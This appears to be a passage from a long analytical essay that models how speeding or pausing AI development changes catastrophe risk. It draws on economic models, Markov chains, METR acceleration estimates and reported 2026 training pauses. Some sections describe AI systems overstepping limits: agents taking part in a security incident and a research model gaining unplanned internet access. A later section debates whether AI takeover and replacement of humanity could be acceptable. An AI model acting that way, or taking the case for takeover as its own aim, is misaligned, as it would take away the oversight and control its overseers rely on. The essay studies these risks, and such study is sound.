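Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones repeats the calculation for a singularity, lowering the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If γ is 2 and AI doesn't extend lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI does extend lives, it rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. It rises because adding the death rate gives a total rate of 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without it, which makes the same yearly welfare worth 11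 times as much with AI.

Part of this large effect comes from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant while people live longer. He also gives an example without permanent growth, in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and a total utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

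Like Bostrom's 97 percent figure, these thresholds apply only if the alternative is never to use AI. Jones accepts that delaying AI may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk.

He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people would think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Giving extinction extra weight would lower the acceptable risks.

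### What happens when the assumptions change?

Growiec and Prettner find much lower acceptable risks than Jones when utility has a ceiling. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and that the discount rate is 3 percent. If γ is 1.5, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent.

Most of the difference comes from how much they assume life is worth today. In their model, life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their published thresholds imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The final column below shows their results recalculated with Jones's value.

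| γ | Value of a year of life implied by their results, in years of consumption | Their acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Greater curvature lowers the acceptable risk in both columns, but the risk falls almost to zero only with their high value of life. Their conclusion that a planner should reject AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life that conflicts with how much people seem willing to pay for safety.

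With γ at 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over the main decisions. At that rate, the years after that together carry only 0.28 percent of the total weight, the same as the immediate risk of extinction the planner would accept. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, extinction would have to be at least 3,567 years away.

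Houlden changes Jones's first model by allowing the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without AI. This makes AI less valuable, because people would eventually become richer anyway. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth from AI and a hazard of 1 percent, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 to 15 years. With more curved utility, society shouldn't use it at all.

He also calculates the effect of a six-month pause. AI would otherwise bring 30 percent growth with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and the pause lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his results, the pause is worthwhile only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. It then raises welfare by up to 3.27 percent. In the other cases, it reduces welfare by around 0.4 percent.

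A pause is less valuable to people who care less about extra wealth, and Jones's stopping rule suggests this is because they would stop using AI sooner and so have less risk to reduce. With 30 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent, a society with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would use AI for 80 years and face a 55 percent risk of catastrophe. With γ at 2, extra wealth matters less, and the society would use AI for only about five years and face a 5 percent risk. Lowering the hazard to 0.95 percent therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe by nearly two percentage points in the first case and about a quarter of a point in the second.

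Houlden's results for longer pauses are less reliable. In his original table, the best choice in many cases was not to pause, but in August 2025 he reported that an error had sometimes kept the code from finding the best answer. With the error corrected, pausing is best in some more cases.

### Which effect dominates?

The table shows which effect of speeding or slowing AI progress usually matters most on each view. A large enough difference in another effect could still outweigh it.

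| Evaluative view | Dominant effect of pace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally, with no discounting and a very long future | Chance of catastrophe | A delay loses only a tiny part of the future |
| Later welfare counts for less, and the good outcome is much better than life today | Date at which the good outcome begins | The discount rate doesn't slow down when progress does |
| Only existing people count, and the good outcome will come too late for them | Value enjoyed beforehand | Their whole lives fall within this period |
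| Only existing people count, and the good outcome could greatly extend their lives | Date at which the good outcome begins | People die while waiting |
| Extra consumption keeps adding welfare without limit | Date at which the good outcome begins | Rapid growth can justify large risks |
| Extra consumption soon adds little, and AI doesn't extend lives | Chance of catastrophe | People have much more to lose than to gain |

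## When do the Markov and stationarity assumptions hold for AI development?

AI development breaks both assumptions. Its pace varies from year to year, and the danger of a new system can depend on what people did before it arrived. Some of these violations are harmless because progress and danger change together, as they do on the common clock described earlier. Others can reverse the effect of speeding up or slowing down.

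### Harmless and harmful failures

In the example chain, the odds of a good ending from the advanced AI state are four to one. A research boom that doubled both exit rates would leave those odds unchanged. If it doubled only the rate of catastrophe, the odds would fall to two to one, and the chance of catastrophe from that state would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

| What the rates depend on | Example | Can it change the chance of catastrophe? |
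|---|---|---|
| A common pace | A recession slows capability research, safety work and misuse equally | No |
| The calendar date | A treaty takes effect in a fixed year, whatever AI can do by then | Yes |
| Time already spent in a state | Testers find more faults the longer they have a system | Yes, unless every exit changes by the same factor |
| Earlier history | Past safety research makes a new system less dangerous | Yes |
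| Other developers | A company cuts its testing because a rival is close behind | Yes |

Two countries could delay the same capability to the same year and still face different risks, if one used the delay for safety research and the other to stockpile chips. In a model that includes only capability, the two countries would be identical. Proposals for slowing AI often focus on the date alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a certain capability level are developed.

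### Adding safety research to the state

A process whose future depends on its history can often be made Markov by including the relevant history in the state. Suppose researchers find a reliable safety method at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the method helps only if they find it before advanced AI arrives. With the method, the hazard in the advanced AI state is 0.01, as in the original chain. Without it, the hazard is 0.04, so the chance of catastrophe from that state is 50 percent instead of 20 percent.

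Someone who tracked only "today" and "advanced AI" would find that the second state's danger depended on how long the first had lasted. If advanced AI arrives after T years, the chance that researchers still lack the method is e^(−0.05T), so the chance of catastrophe from then on is

0.2 + 0.3 × e^(−0.05T)

This is 49 percent after one year, 38 percent after ten and 27 percent after thirty.

Splitting each transient state in two, with and without the method, removes this memory. The world starts in today's state without the method. It moves to advanced AI at 0.10, to catastrophe at 0.01 and to having the method at 0.05, a total of 0.16. The chance of a secure future is

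(0.10/0.16 × 0.5) + (0.05/0.16 × 0.10/0.11 × 0.8) = 0.540

The first term covers the worlds where advanced AI arrives before the method, and the second covers those where the method comes first.

| Speed of everything except safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Half | 41.6% |
| Original | 46.0% |
| Double | 49.5% |

If safety research also doubles its speed, the chance returns to 46.0 percent even though the process has memory, because the larger chain is an ordinary Markov chain and all its rates have changed by the same factor. The danger came from speeding up AI while the search for a safety method continued at its old rate.

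Besides safety knowledge, the state may also need to include how each AI system was built. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems capable of building their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. If so, two systems with the same abilities could carry different risks because people designed one and AI designed most of the other.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

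A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop chip factories, so it may create the hardware overhang that McAleese warns about, which could allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have about 3.3 times as many chips after a one-year pause and almost 11 times as many after two years.

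The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score and gives a rough idea of how large the jump could be. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. Training with 3.3 times as much compute would therefore add

6.5 × ln(3.3) = 7.8 points

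For comparison, they report a 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the much later Claude Opus 4.8. A one-year pause could store up about half of that improvement, if developers put all the extra chips into training.

Better algorithms can pile up as well. If researchers kept making training three times as efficient each year, which is one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the stored improvement would rise to about 15 points. But some algorithmic improvements work only at a large scale. In an extreme case that the paper considers, capability is

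C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, so C is 100. Raising A to 30 while T stays at 10 leaves C at 100. If T then rises to 33, C jumps to 990. In such a world, limiting the chip stock during a pause would prevent almost all of the later jump, even if research on algorithms continued.

The jump matters because catching up quickly may be riskier than never having paused. The table compares three ways of making two normal years' progress. It uses the earlier formula for the safest speed, in which the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and the danger from rushing is 0.4 percent times the square of the speed.

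| Path | Risk during the pause | Risk during progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, then two years at normal speed | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One-year pause, then two years at normal speed | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| One-year pause, then one year at double speed | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Safety work during the pause would have to cut the later risk by 10 percent to make up for the danger on the second path, and by 47 percent on the third. The case for a pause therefore depends partly on what happens to the chips.

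The overhang could be smaller than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better AI brings in money for more chips, and a long pause would weaken that loop. Extra chips can also make AI safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. A company short of chips might have to choose between monitoring and research.

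### When waiting time matters

In a semi-Markov process, the rates can depend on both the current state and how long the process has been in it. What happened before the process entered that state still makes no difference.

Suppose the hazard in the advanced AI state is 0.02 a year for the first ten years, while people learn to manage the technology, and 0.005 a year afterwards. The rate of reaching the secure future stays at 0.04 a year. The chance of catastrophe from this state is then 21.1 percent. Doubling all the rates and halving the learning period to five years leaves that chance unchanged. If people still need ten years to learn, doubling the rates raises it to 26.6 percent, because the world is more likely to leave the state before the hazard falls.

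A rule Anthropic has adopted makes waiting time matter in this way. The company now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rate of moving from "newly trained" to "in use for AI research" is therefore zero for the first two weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter period to competitive pressure.

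The difference could matter if tests take time. Suppose testers need an average of 30 days to find a dangerous fault, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 37 percent chance of finding it within 14 days, 86 percent within 60 and 95 percent within 90. If AI made the testers twice as fast, their chance of finding it within 14 days would rise to 61 percent.

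One way to restore the Markov property is to divide a fixed wait into stages of random length. A single stage that averages 14 days approximates a fixed 14-day wait poorly, since it would end on the first day 7 percent of the time. Fourteen stages that average one day each also take 14 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 days. With 196 shorter stages, the standard deviation falls to one day. The simplest solution is often to include the number of days elapsed in the state.

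### Rivals who respond to each other

AI companies watch one another closely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A model of one company that leaves out its rivals will therefore miss much of what determines that company's pace.

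In a model of two companies, each works either carefully or fast. Each company switches at a rate of 1 a year when its rival is working the other way and 0.2 a year when its rival is working the same way. In the long run, each is fast half the time. Because they respond to each other, both are fast 42 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if their choices were independent.

Whether companies respond to each other affects the risk if racing is especially dangerous. With a hazard of 4 percent a year when both companies are fast and 0.5 percent otherwise, the average hazard is about 1.4 percent if they act independently and about 2.0 percent if they respond to each other.

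The same dependence makes a credible promise more valuable. If one company committed to working carefully, the other would work fast only 17 percent of the time instead of 50. This relies on the invented assumption that one company's caution encourages the other's. A rival might instead speed up to take the lead.

Companies can also affect each other's pace without meaning to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI systems that help to improve their successors. When organisations share improvements, AI progress across the field can become self-amplifying even if no organisation could achieve this alone. Separate models of each company would then predict steady progress while the industry as a whole accelerated.

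Including both companies' current pace in the state restores the Markov property in the two-company example. Real companies also act on their expectations about others, such as whether a promise will last or a new law will pass. The state would have to include those expectations too, and they are much harder to observe than a company's latest model.

### What a larger state costs in data

Every added variable multiplies the number of states. If capability, safety knowledge, the chip stock and a rival's position each have three levels, there are 81 combinations. If the world could move from any combination to any other, a modeller would need 6,480 transition rates and 81 hazards, one for each combination. Allowing only one variable to change at a time, by one level, would reduce the number of rates to 432 but still require 81 hazards. The historical record is a single path through these states,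 with no existential catastrophes from which to estimate the hazards.

Economists avoid some of this by assuming smooth relationships between a few quantities. The fullest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model follows five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for each of three uses (training, experiments and running models). Each stock can affect its own growth and that of the other four, which makes 25 possible effects. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler version without the wider economy to estimate whether progress will accelerate, but even that lacks important data. They found no figures for company spending on running AI models for research, and few for the computing power used to train models since 2024. The five stocks don't include safety knowledge, because the paper studies how fast AI improves and not how dangerous it is.

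One proposal is for companies to measure the value of different inputs by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Safety researchers could use similar questions to find out whether the same increases would speed up their own work as much.

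Publishing some of the missing information could speed up AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, about an outside review of the company's research. He says Anthropic withheld many details partly because they could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that withholding them makes the reviewers' work harder to check.

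A simpler model that treats the chip stock as fixed may be good enough for a decision that covers a short period. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the stock grows by about 4 percent in 11 days and 15 percent in six weeks, so the assumption introduces little error. It would be badly wrong for a two-year pause.

### When ignorance looks like a falling hazard

An expected hazard can fall even if the true hazard never changes. Suppose it is either 2 percent or 0.1 percent a year, and both are equally likely. The expected hazard is 1.05 percent. A world with the higher hazard has a 36.8 percent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 95.1 percent for a world with the lower one. After 50 safe years, the probability that the higher hazard is the true one is therefore

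0.368 / (0.368 + 0.951) = 27.9%

The expected hazard is now 0.279 × 2 percent + 0.721 × 0.1 percent, or about 0.63 percent.

| Safe years so far | Probability that the hazard is 2% | Expected hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.96% |
| 50 | 28% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.14% |

The numbers in the last column fall because people learn over the years which kind of world they are probably living in, not because waiting makes that world safer. A pause justified by the falling numbers would do nothing to reduce the danger.

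Treating the average hazard as constant causes a different error. A constant annual hazard of 1.05 percent gives a 35 percent chance of surviving a century. If the two hazards are equally likely, the chance is 52 percent, because nearly all the worlds with the low hazard survive. Over 1,000 years, the chances are 0.003 percent and 18 percent, respectively.

This uncertainty also affects when to launch a dangerous AI. In the earlier example, where the launch risk starts at 20 percent, developers should wait about 46 years if they know the background hazard is 0.1 percent, and launch immediately if they know it is 2 percent. If the two hazards are equally likely, the launch rule still works with the expected hazard, updated after each year without a catastrophe. The best delay is then about 3.3 years, which gives an 80.3 percent chance of a secure future. If developers could learn the true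 hazard at the start, the average chance would rise to 86.8 percent, so research into background risks could be worth more than many years of waiting.

Adding beliefs to the state makes the process Markov again. The next year's expected hazard then depends on the present state of the world and the probability people now assign to each hazard, not on when they acquired the evidence.

### Only survivors can look back

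This calculation treats 50 years of survival as evidence. One objection is that nobody can observe a world that has already ended, so anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived, whatever the hazard was. Those 50 years might therefore seem to be no evidence about the hazard.

If 500 worlds have the higher hazard and 500 have the lower, about 184 and 476 of them, respectively, survive 50 years. The higher-hazard worlds then make up 27.9 percent of the survivors, which matches the earlier result. All the surviving worlds have a clean record, whichever hazard they face. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason as though their world were picked at random from these survivors. Someone who rejects that idea may keep the expected hazard at 1.05 percent, however many years pass without a catastrophe.

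The objection is much stronger against estimating a hazard by counting past human extinctions. The count is zero in every world where anyone is left to count, even if the hazard was 10 percent a year, at which fewer than 1 percent of worlds would last 50 years. The survival of other mammals, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use to bound natural risk, helps with this problem because people could have observed those species die out.

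Smaller incidents provide more evidence because people usually survive them, but survivors may still undercount them. Suppose a serious AI incident happens once every ten years on average and has a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation. Survivors will have seen only one incident every 20 years on average. Unless they can work out how close each one came to disaster, they will underestimate both how often incidents happen and how dangerous they are.

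### Has AI progress changed speed?

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, although a correction that March reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

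These figures are evidence against a constant pace, but how much the pace has changed is uncertain. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened it by a fifth. METR also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, omits some models and adds others well after their release, which can make progress look uneven.

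An accelerating process can still be stationary if its pace depends on the level of capability and not on the date. This holds if each doubling takes less time because more capable AI speeds up research, but not if it takes less time because investors happened to spend more after 2023. These explanations are hard to separate in a single history, since later models are also more capable. Comparing companies that reached the same level of capability in different years would be a better test.

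The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

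Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because individual speed isn't the same as a whole company's progress. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't examine it.

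It is also debatable whether AI progress has sped up or only jumped ahead once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, which in Ord's terms is an advancement instead of a speed-up. Results from unreleased models make this explanation much less convincing.

None of these studies measures whether safety work has sped up too. If it hasn't, the four-state example suggests that the acceleration raises the chance of catastrophe.

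### Will the acceleration feed itself?

If AI keeps speeding up its own development, past rates will be a poor guide to future ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this could continue without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, it happens when

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The first factor is roughly 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and Epoch's index. The middle factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

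To estimate the actual effect, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true average may be lower. But they also expect each additional point to have a larger effect than the last, so the effect per point for the latest models could be much higher than the average.

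In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Speed alone also wouldn't show whether feedback has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without it.

History can matter here even when two AI developers have reached the same overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which happen when AI improves only some parts of the development process. Suppose training involves two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their costs add up:

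1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

One developer has A₁ = 2 and A₂ = 6, while another has A₁ = 3 and A₂ = 3. Both have an overall efficiency of 1.5. If AI doubles A₂ for both, overall efficiency rises by 14 percent for the first developer and 33 percent for the second. The first has used up more of the easy gains, and even a perfect second process could not raise its overall efficiency above 2.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. How much the robot can pick tomorrow depends on both its skill and what is left on the tree. A single capability score doesn't include the efficiency of each process or the number of easy improvements remaining, but a model could restore the Markov property by recording either one.

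### Pauses after the 2026 incidents

Events also affected the pace of AI development in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents took part in a serious security incident outside the company. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company didn't regard its new measures as simply a reaction to the incident.

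OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

Anthropic's delay had a different cause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He also said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, so the length of the delay depends on the state of its safety work.

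Pausing after warning incidents can be more useful than pausing for the same length of time at random. Suppose a company's work has a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe in normal periods and a 4 percent chance per year in dangerous ones, which make up a fifth of the time. If the company works continuously, a year's worth of progress carries a 1.2 percent risk. If it pauses at random for a fifth of the time, the same progress takes 15 months and still carries a 1.2 percent risk, because a fifth of the work still happens in dangerous periods. If it pauses only in dangerous periods, the progress also takes 15 months, but the risk falls to 0.5 percent. This assumes that incidents reliably identify the dangerous periods and that the company creates no danger while paused.

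The pauses were also selective, so they didn't slow every rate by the same factor. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. In the four-state example, this would raise the rate of finding a safety method and lower the rate at which advanced AI arrives. But Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay. Some progress is therefore accumulating for later use, as it would in a hardware overhang.

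Pauses could in principle help separate the effect of the date from the effect of a company's own work. If a company resumed where it had stopped, its progress would depend mainly on its work. If it quickly returned to its old trend, improvements elsewhere or stored computing power would explain more of its progress. But the 2026 pauses were probably too short to show the difference. With a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by about 6 percent in 11 days and 25 percent in six weeks. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so neither change would be distinguishable from measurement error.

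## What if the catastrophe is not permanent or not worthless?

The results so far assume that catastrophe is permanent and worth nothing. But a collapsed civilisation might recover, AI systems that replaced humanity might have good lives, and a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction. Each possibility changes how much risk is worth taking for faster progress.

### Giving the catastrophe a value

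Let K be the expected value of everything that happens after the catastrophe. A catastrophe then loses V − K instead of all of V, so the earlier equation for the continuation value, without discounting, becomes

dV/dt = h·(V − K) − u

A small jump ahead therefore pays only if

h·(V − K) > u

The earlier condition, h·V > u, is the case where K is zero. In the example chain, today's hazard is 0.01 and the flow value is 1, so the continuation value V must exceed the catastrophe's value K by more than 100. If half the continuation value survives the catastrophe, V must exceed 200 instead of 100.

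Jumping from today's state to advanced AI is worthwhile if W − K is above 75. In the table, W, the value of the secure future, is 100.

| What follows the catastrophe | K | Starting today | Starting with advanced AI | Effect of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 118.2 | 120.0 | +1.8 |
| A future half as good as the secure one | 50 | 131.8 | 130.0 | −1.8 |
| A future just as good | 100 | 145.5 | 140.0 | −5.5 |
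| A future as bad as the secure one is good | −100 | 90.9 | 100.0 | +9.1 |
| A far worse future | −500 | −18.2 | 20.0 | +38.2 |

The first row describes extinction with no successors, and all the earlier thresholds apply to it unchanged. A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for the jump here only because the jump lowers the chance of catastrophe from 27.3 to 20 percent. If moving faster raised that chance, a worse catastrophe would strengthen the case for going slowly.

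### If AI systems replace humanity

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that an AI takeover differs from an asteroid that destroys all complex life, because the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. He thinks total utilitarians have no clear reason to expect that civilisation to be worth less than a human one.

One of his reasons is that consciousness doesn't seem rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. AI systems trained on human writing would also pick up human ideas about what matters. And most people aren't utilitarians. They want to preserve wild land, for example, even if data centres built there could support huge numbers of conscious AIs.

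Barnett still thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't consider it far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. He therefore supports AI alignment work but doubts that a long delay would benefit people alive today if the risk of extinction is below about one in three.

That figure resembles Jones's result for logarithmic utility. Jones's result compares using AI with never using it, so it can't show that a delay would be harmful. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

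The example chain can represent his contrast with the asteroid if we assume that every catastrophe in today's state leaves nothing, while every catastrophe in the advanced AI state leaves AI successors whose future is worth some share of W.

| Share of W that AI successors keep | W needed to justify skipping today's state | W needed to justify skipping the advanced AI state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 200 |
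| 15% | 72 | 235 |
| 50% | 67 | 400 |
| 90% | 61 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 60 | Never worthwhile |

If AI successors would be valuable, reaching advanced AI quickly becomes slightly more attractive, because even a failure there preserves something. Hurrying out of the advanced AI state becomes much less attractive, because there is less to lose by staying. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly restates Ord's question about humanity's end date in terms of when morally important beings die out. If AI successors count as such beings, human extinction need not be the end of Ord's curve.

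### How much would the successors be worth?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Barnett overlooks where most of the value would come from. He believes a future's value depends mainly on whether someone deliberately tries to create good lives, rather than on whether the AI systems that run the economy are conscious. Even two civilisations that both wanted to create good experiences might disagree about which are best, so one could judge that the other gets a hundredth as much value from the same computing power. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge on views like his own more than AI systems would.

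Barnett replies that unaligned AI systems might care more about creating good lives than humans do. A large population of AIs with modest resources could also contain more welfare than a small population of very rich humans.

Another participant answers with a calculation. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours. A future that weighed humanity's sets equally would give yours a weight of one in 1,000. If an unaligned AI drew its values at random from the million, yours would have an expected weight of one in a million, however many sets it drew. Barnett objects that future generations of humans will also have different values. The reply is that they will at least share more of our background than an AI would, and so probably more of our values.

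The calculation shows why someone with particular values would prefer not to draw again. It doesn't show that the new values would be worse from an impartial point of view, a claim Barnett disputes. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he cites the apparently ethical behaviour of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as evidence that AI systems can learn human morality. He accepts that this doesn't prove smarter systems will be easy to align.

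Even if human and AI futures have the same expected value, keeping control could be better because people could still choose AI successors later. Suppose a human future is worth 100 and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200. Handing over control now is worth 100 on average. Waiting until people know which AI future to expect is worth 150 on average, because they would hand over control only if the AI future were worth 200.

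This benefit disappears if people would never hand over control, even after learning that doing so would be better. Barnett adds that delay isn't neutral, because the present generation will die and another will replace it either way.

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In a separate forum exchange, one participant guessed that AI systems that took over might capture 10 to 30 percent of the future's value. The other, who cared mainly about people now alive, gave rough scores to four outcomes:

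| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100 | 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 15 | 25 |

Both participants thought a takeover would lose most of the value. The case for speed comes mainly from the drop in score from 100 to 50 during a century's wait. On these scores, even a century's delay that removed all the danger would be worthwhile only if the launch risk were above 59 percent. But if the scores change at a steady proportional rate over the century, then when the launch risk is 10 percent, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by about 0.7 percentage points, which is less than McAleese's guess of one point a year.

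### Do long-run effects wash out?

Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict how today's choices will affect the distant future. If those effects fade, or "wash out", even someone who cares about future generations should focus on the near term. He argues that people often compare the long-run benefits of safety work with only the short-run benefits of faster AI, although both could have long-run effects.

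Whether effects fade depends on which states are absorbing. Suppose control of civilisation can pass between humans and AI systems at a rate of 0.1 percent a year in each direction. Starting under human control rather than AI control then raises the chance of human control t years later by e^(−0.002t), which is 13.5 percentage points after 1,000 years and about 0.005 points after 5,000. In this world, Barnett is right that the starting point hardly matters in the end.

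If neither side can ever lose control, the difference stays at 100 points forever. If AI control is permanent but humans can still lose control at 0.1 percent a year, preventing a takeover now preserves human control for 1,000 years on average. A participant in the discussion suggests that the generation that first creates artificial general intelligence will have far more influence on the distant future than the millionth generation after it. That is plausible if the transition permanently fixes something, such as which values guide AI systems, but much less so if later generations can reverse it.

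The argument also can't apply to extinction with no successors, which nothing could reverse. Nor does it establish how fast AI should progress in the near term. In another comment, Barnett, writing as MatthewJBar, admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

### Outcomes worse than nothing

*Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's work, objects to treating a 20 percent existential risk as an 80 percent chance of survival. People could survive an existential catastrophe and live under permanent tyranny. If their lives were bad enough, K would be negative.

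When several kinds of catastrophe are possible, each needs its own hazard and value. The condition for jumping ahead becomes

h₁·(V − K₁) + h₂·(V − K₂) + … > u

For example, suppose V is 100, the yearly hazard of extinction (worth 0) is 0.8 percent, and the yearly hazard of tyranny (worth −500) is 0.2 percent. The expected yearly loss is 0.8 from extinction and 1.2 from tyranny, so tyranny accounts for three-fifths of the loss even though it is only a fifth of the total hazard.

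A policy could therefore make catastrophe less likely and still be harmful. A slowdown that cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points would gain 2 units of value but lose 3 if enforcing it raised the chance of tyranny by half a point. Fast progress could have the same problem if it helped a small group seize power before anyone could stop them.

The date of the catastrophe also matters if the future after it is bad. Suppose the secure future is worth w a year until a remote fixed date, as before, but the alternative is a tyranny worth −z a year until the same date. Doubling every rate leaves the chance of tyranny at 27.3 percent, but a tyranny that does occur begins 11.2 years sooner on average, which adds 3.1z of expected harm. With w at 3, doubling the rates would otherwise gain 9 units, so it becomes a net loss if z is above about 2.9.

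It isn't clear whether people or AI systems would rule worse. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of rough notes, argues that a person who took over the world might act from sadism or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would be more likely to waste the future than to make it cruel. Developers can also train AI systems to be kind, whereas evolution often favored selfishness.

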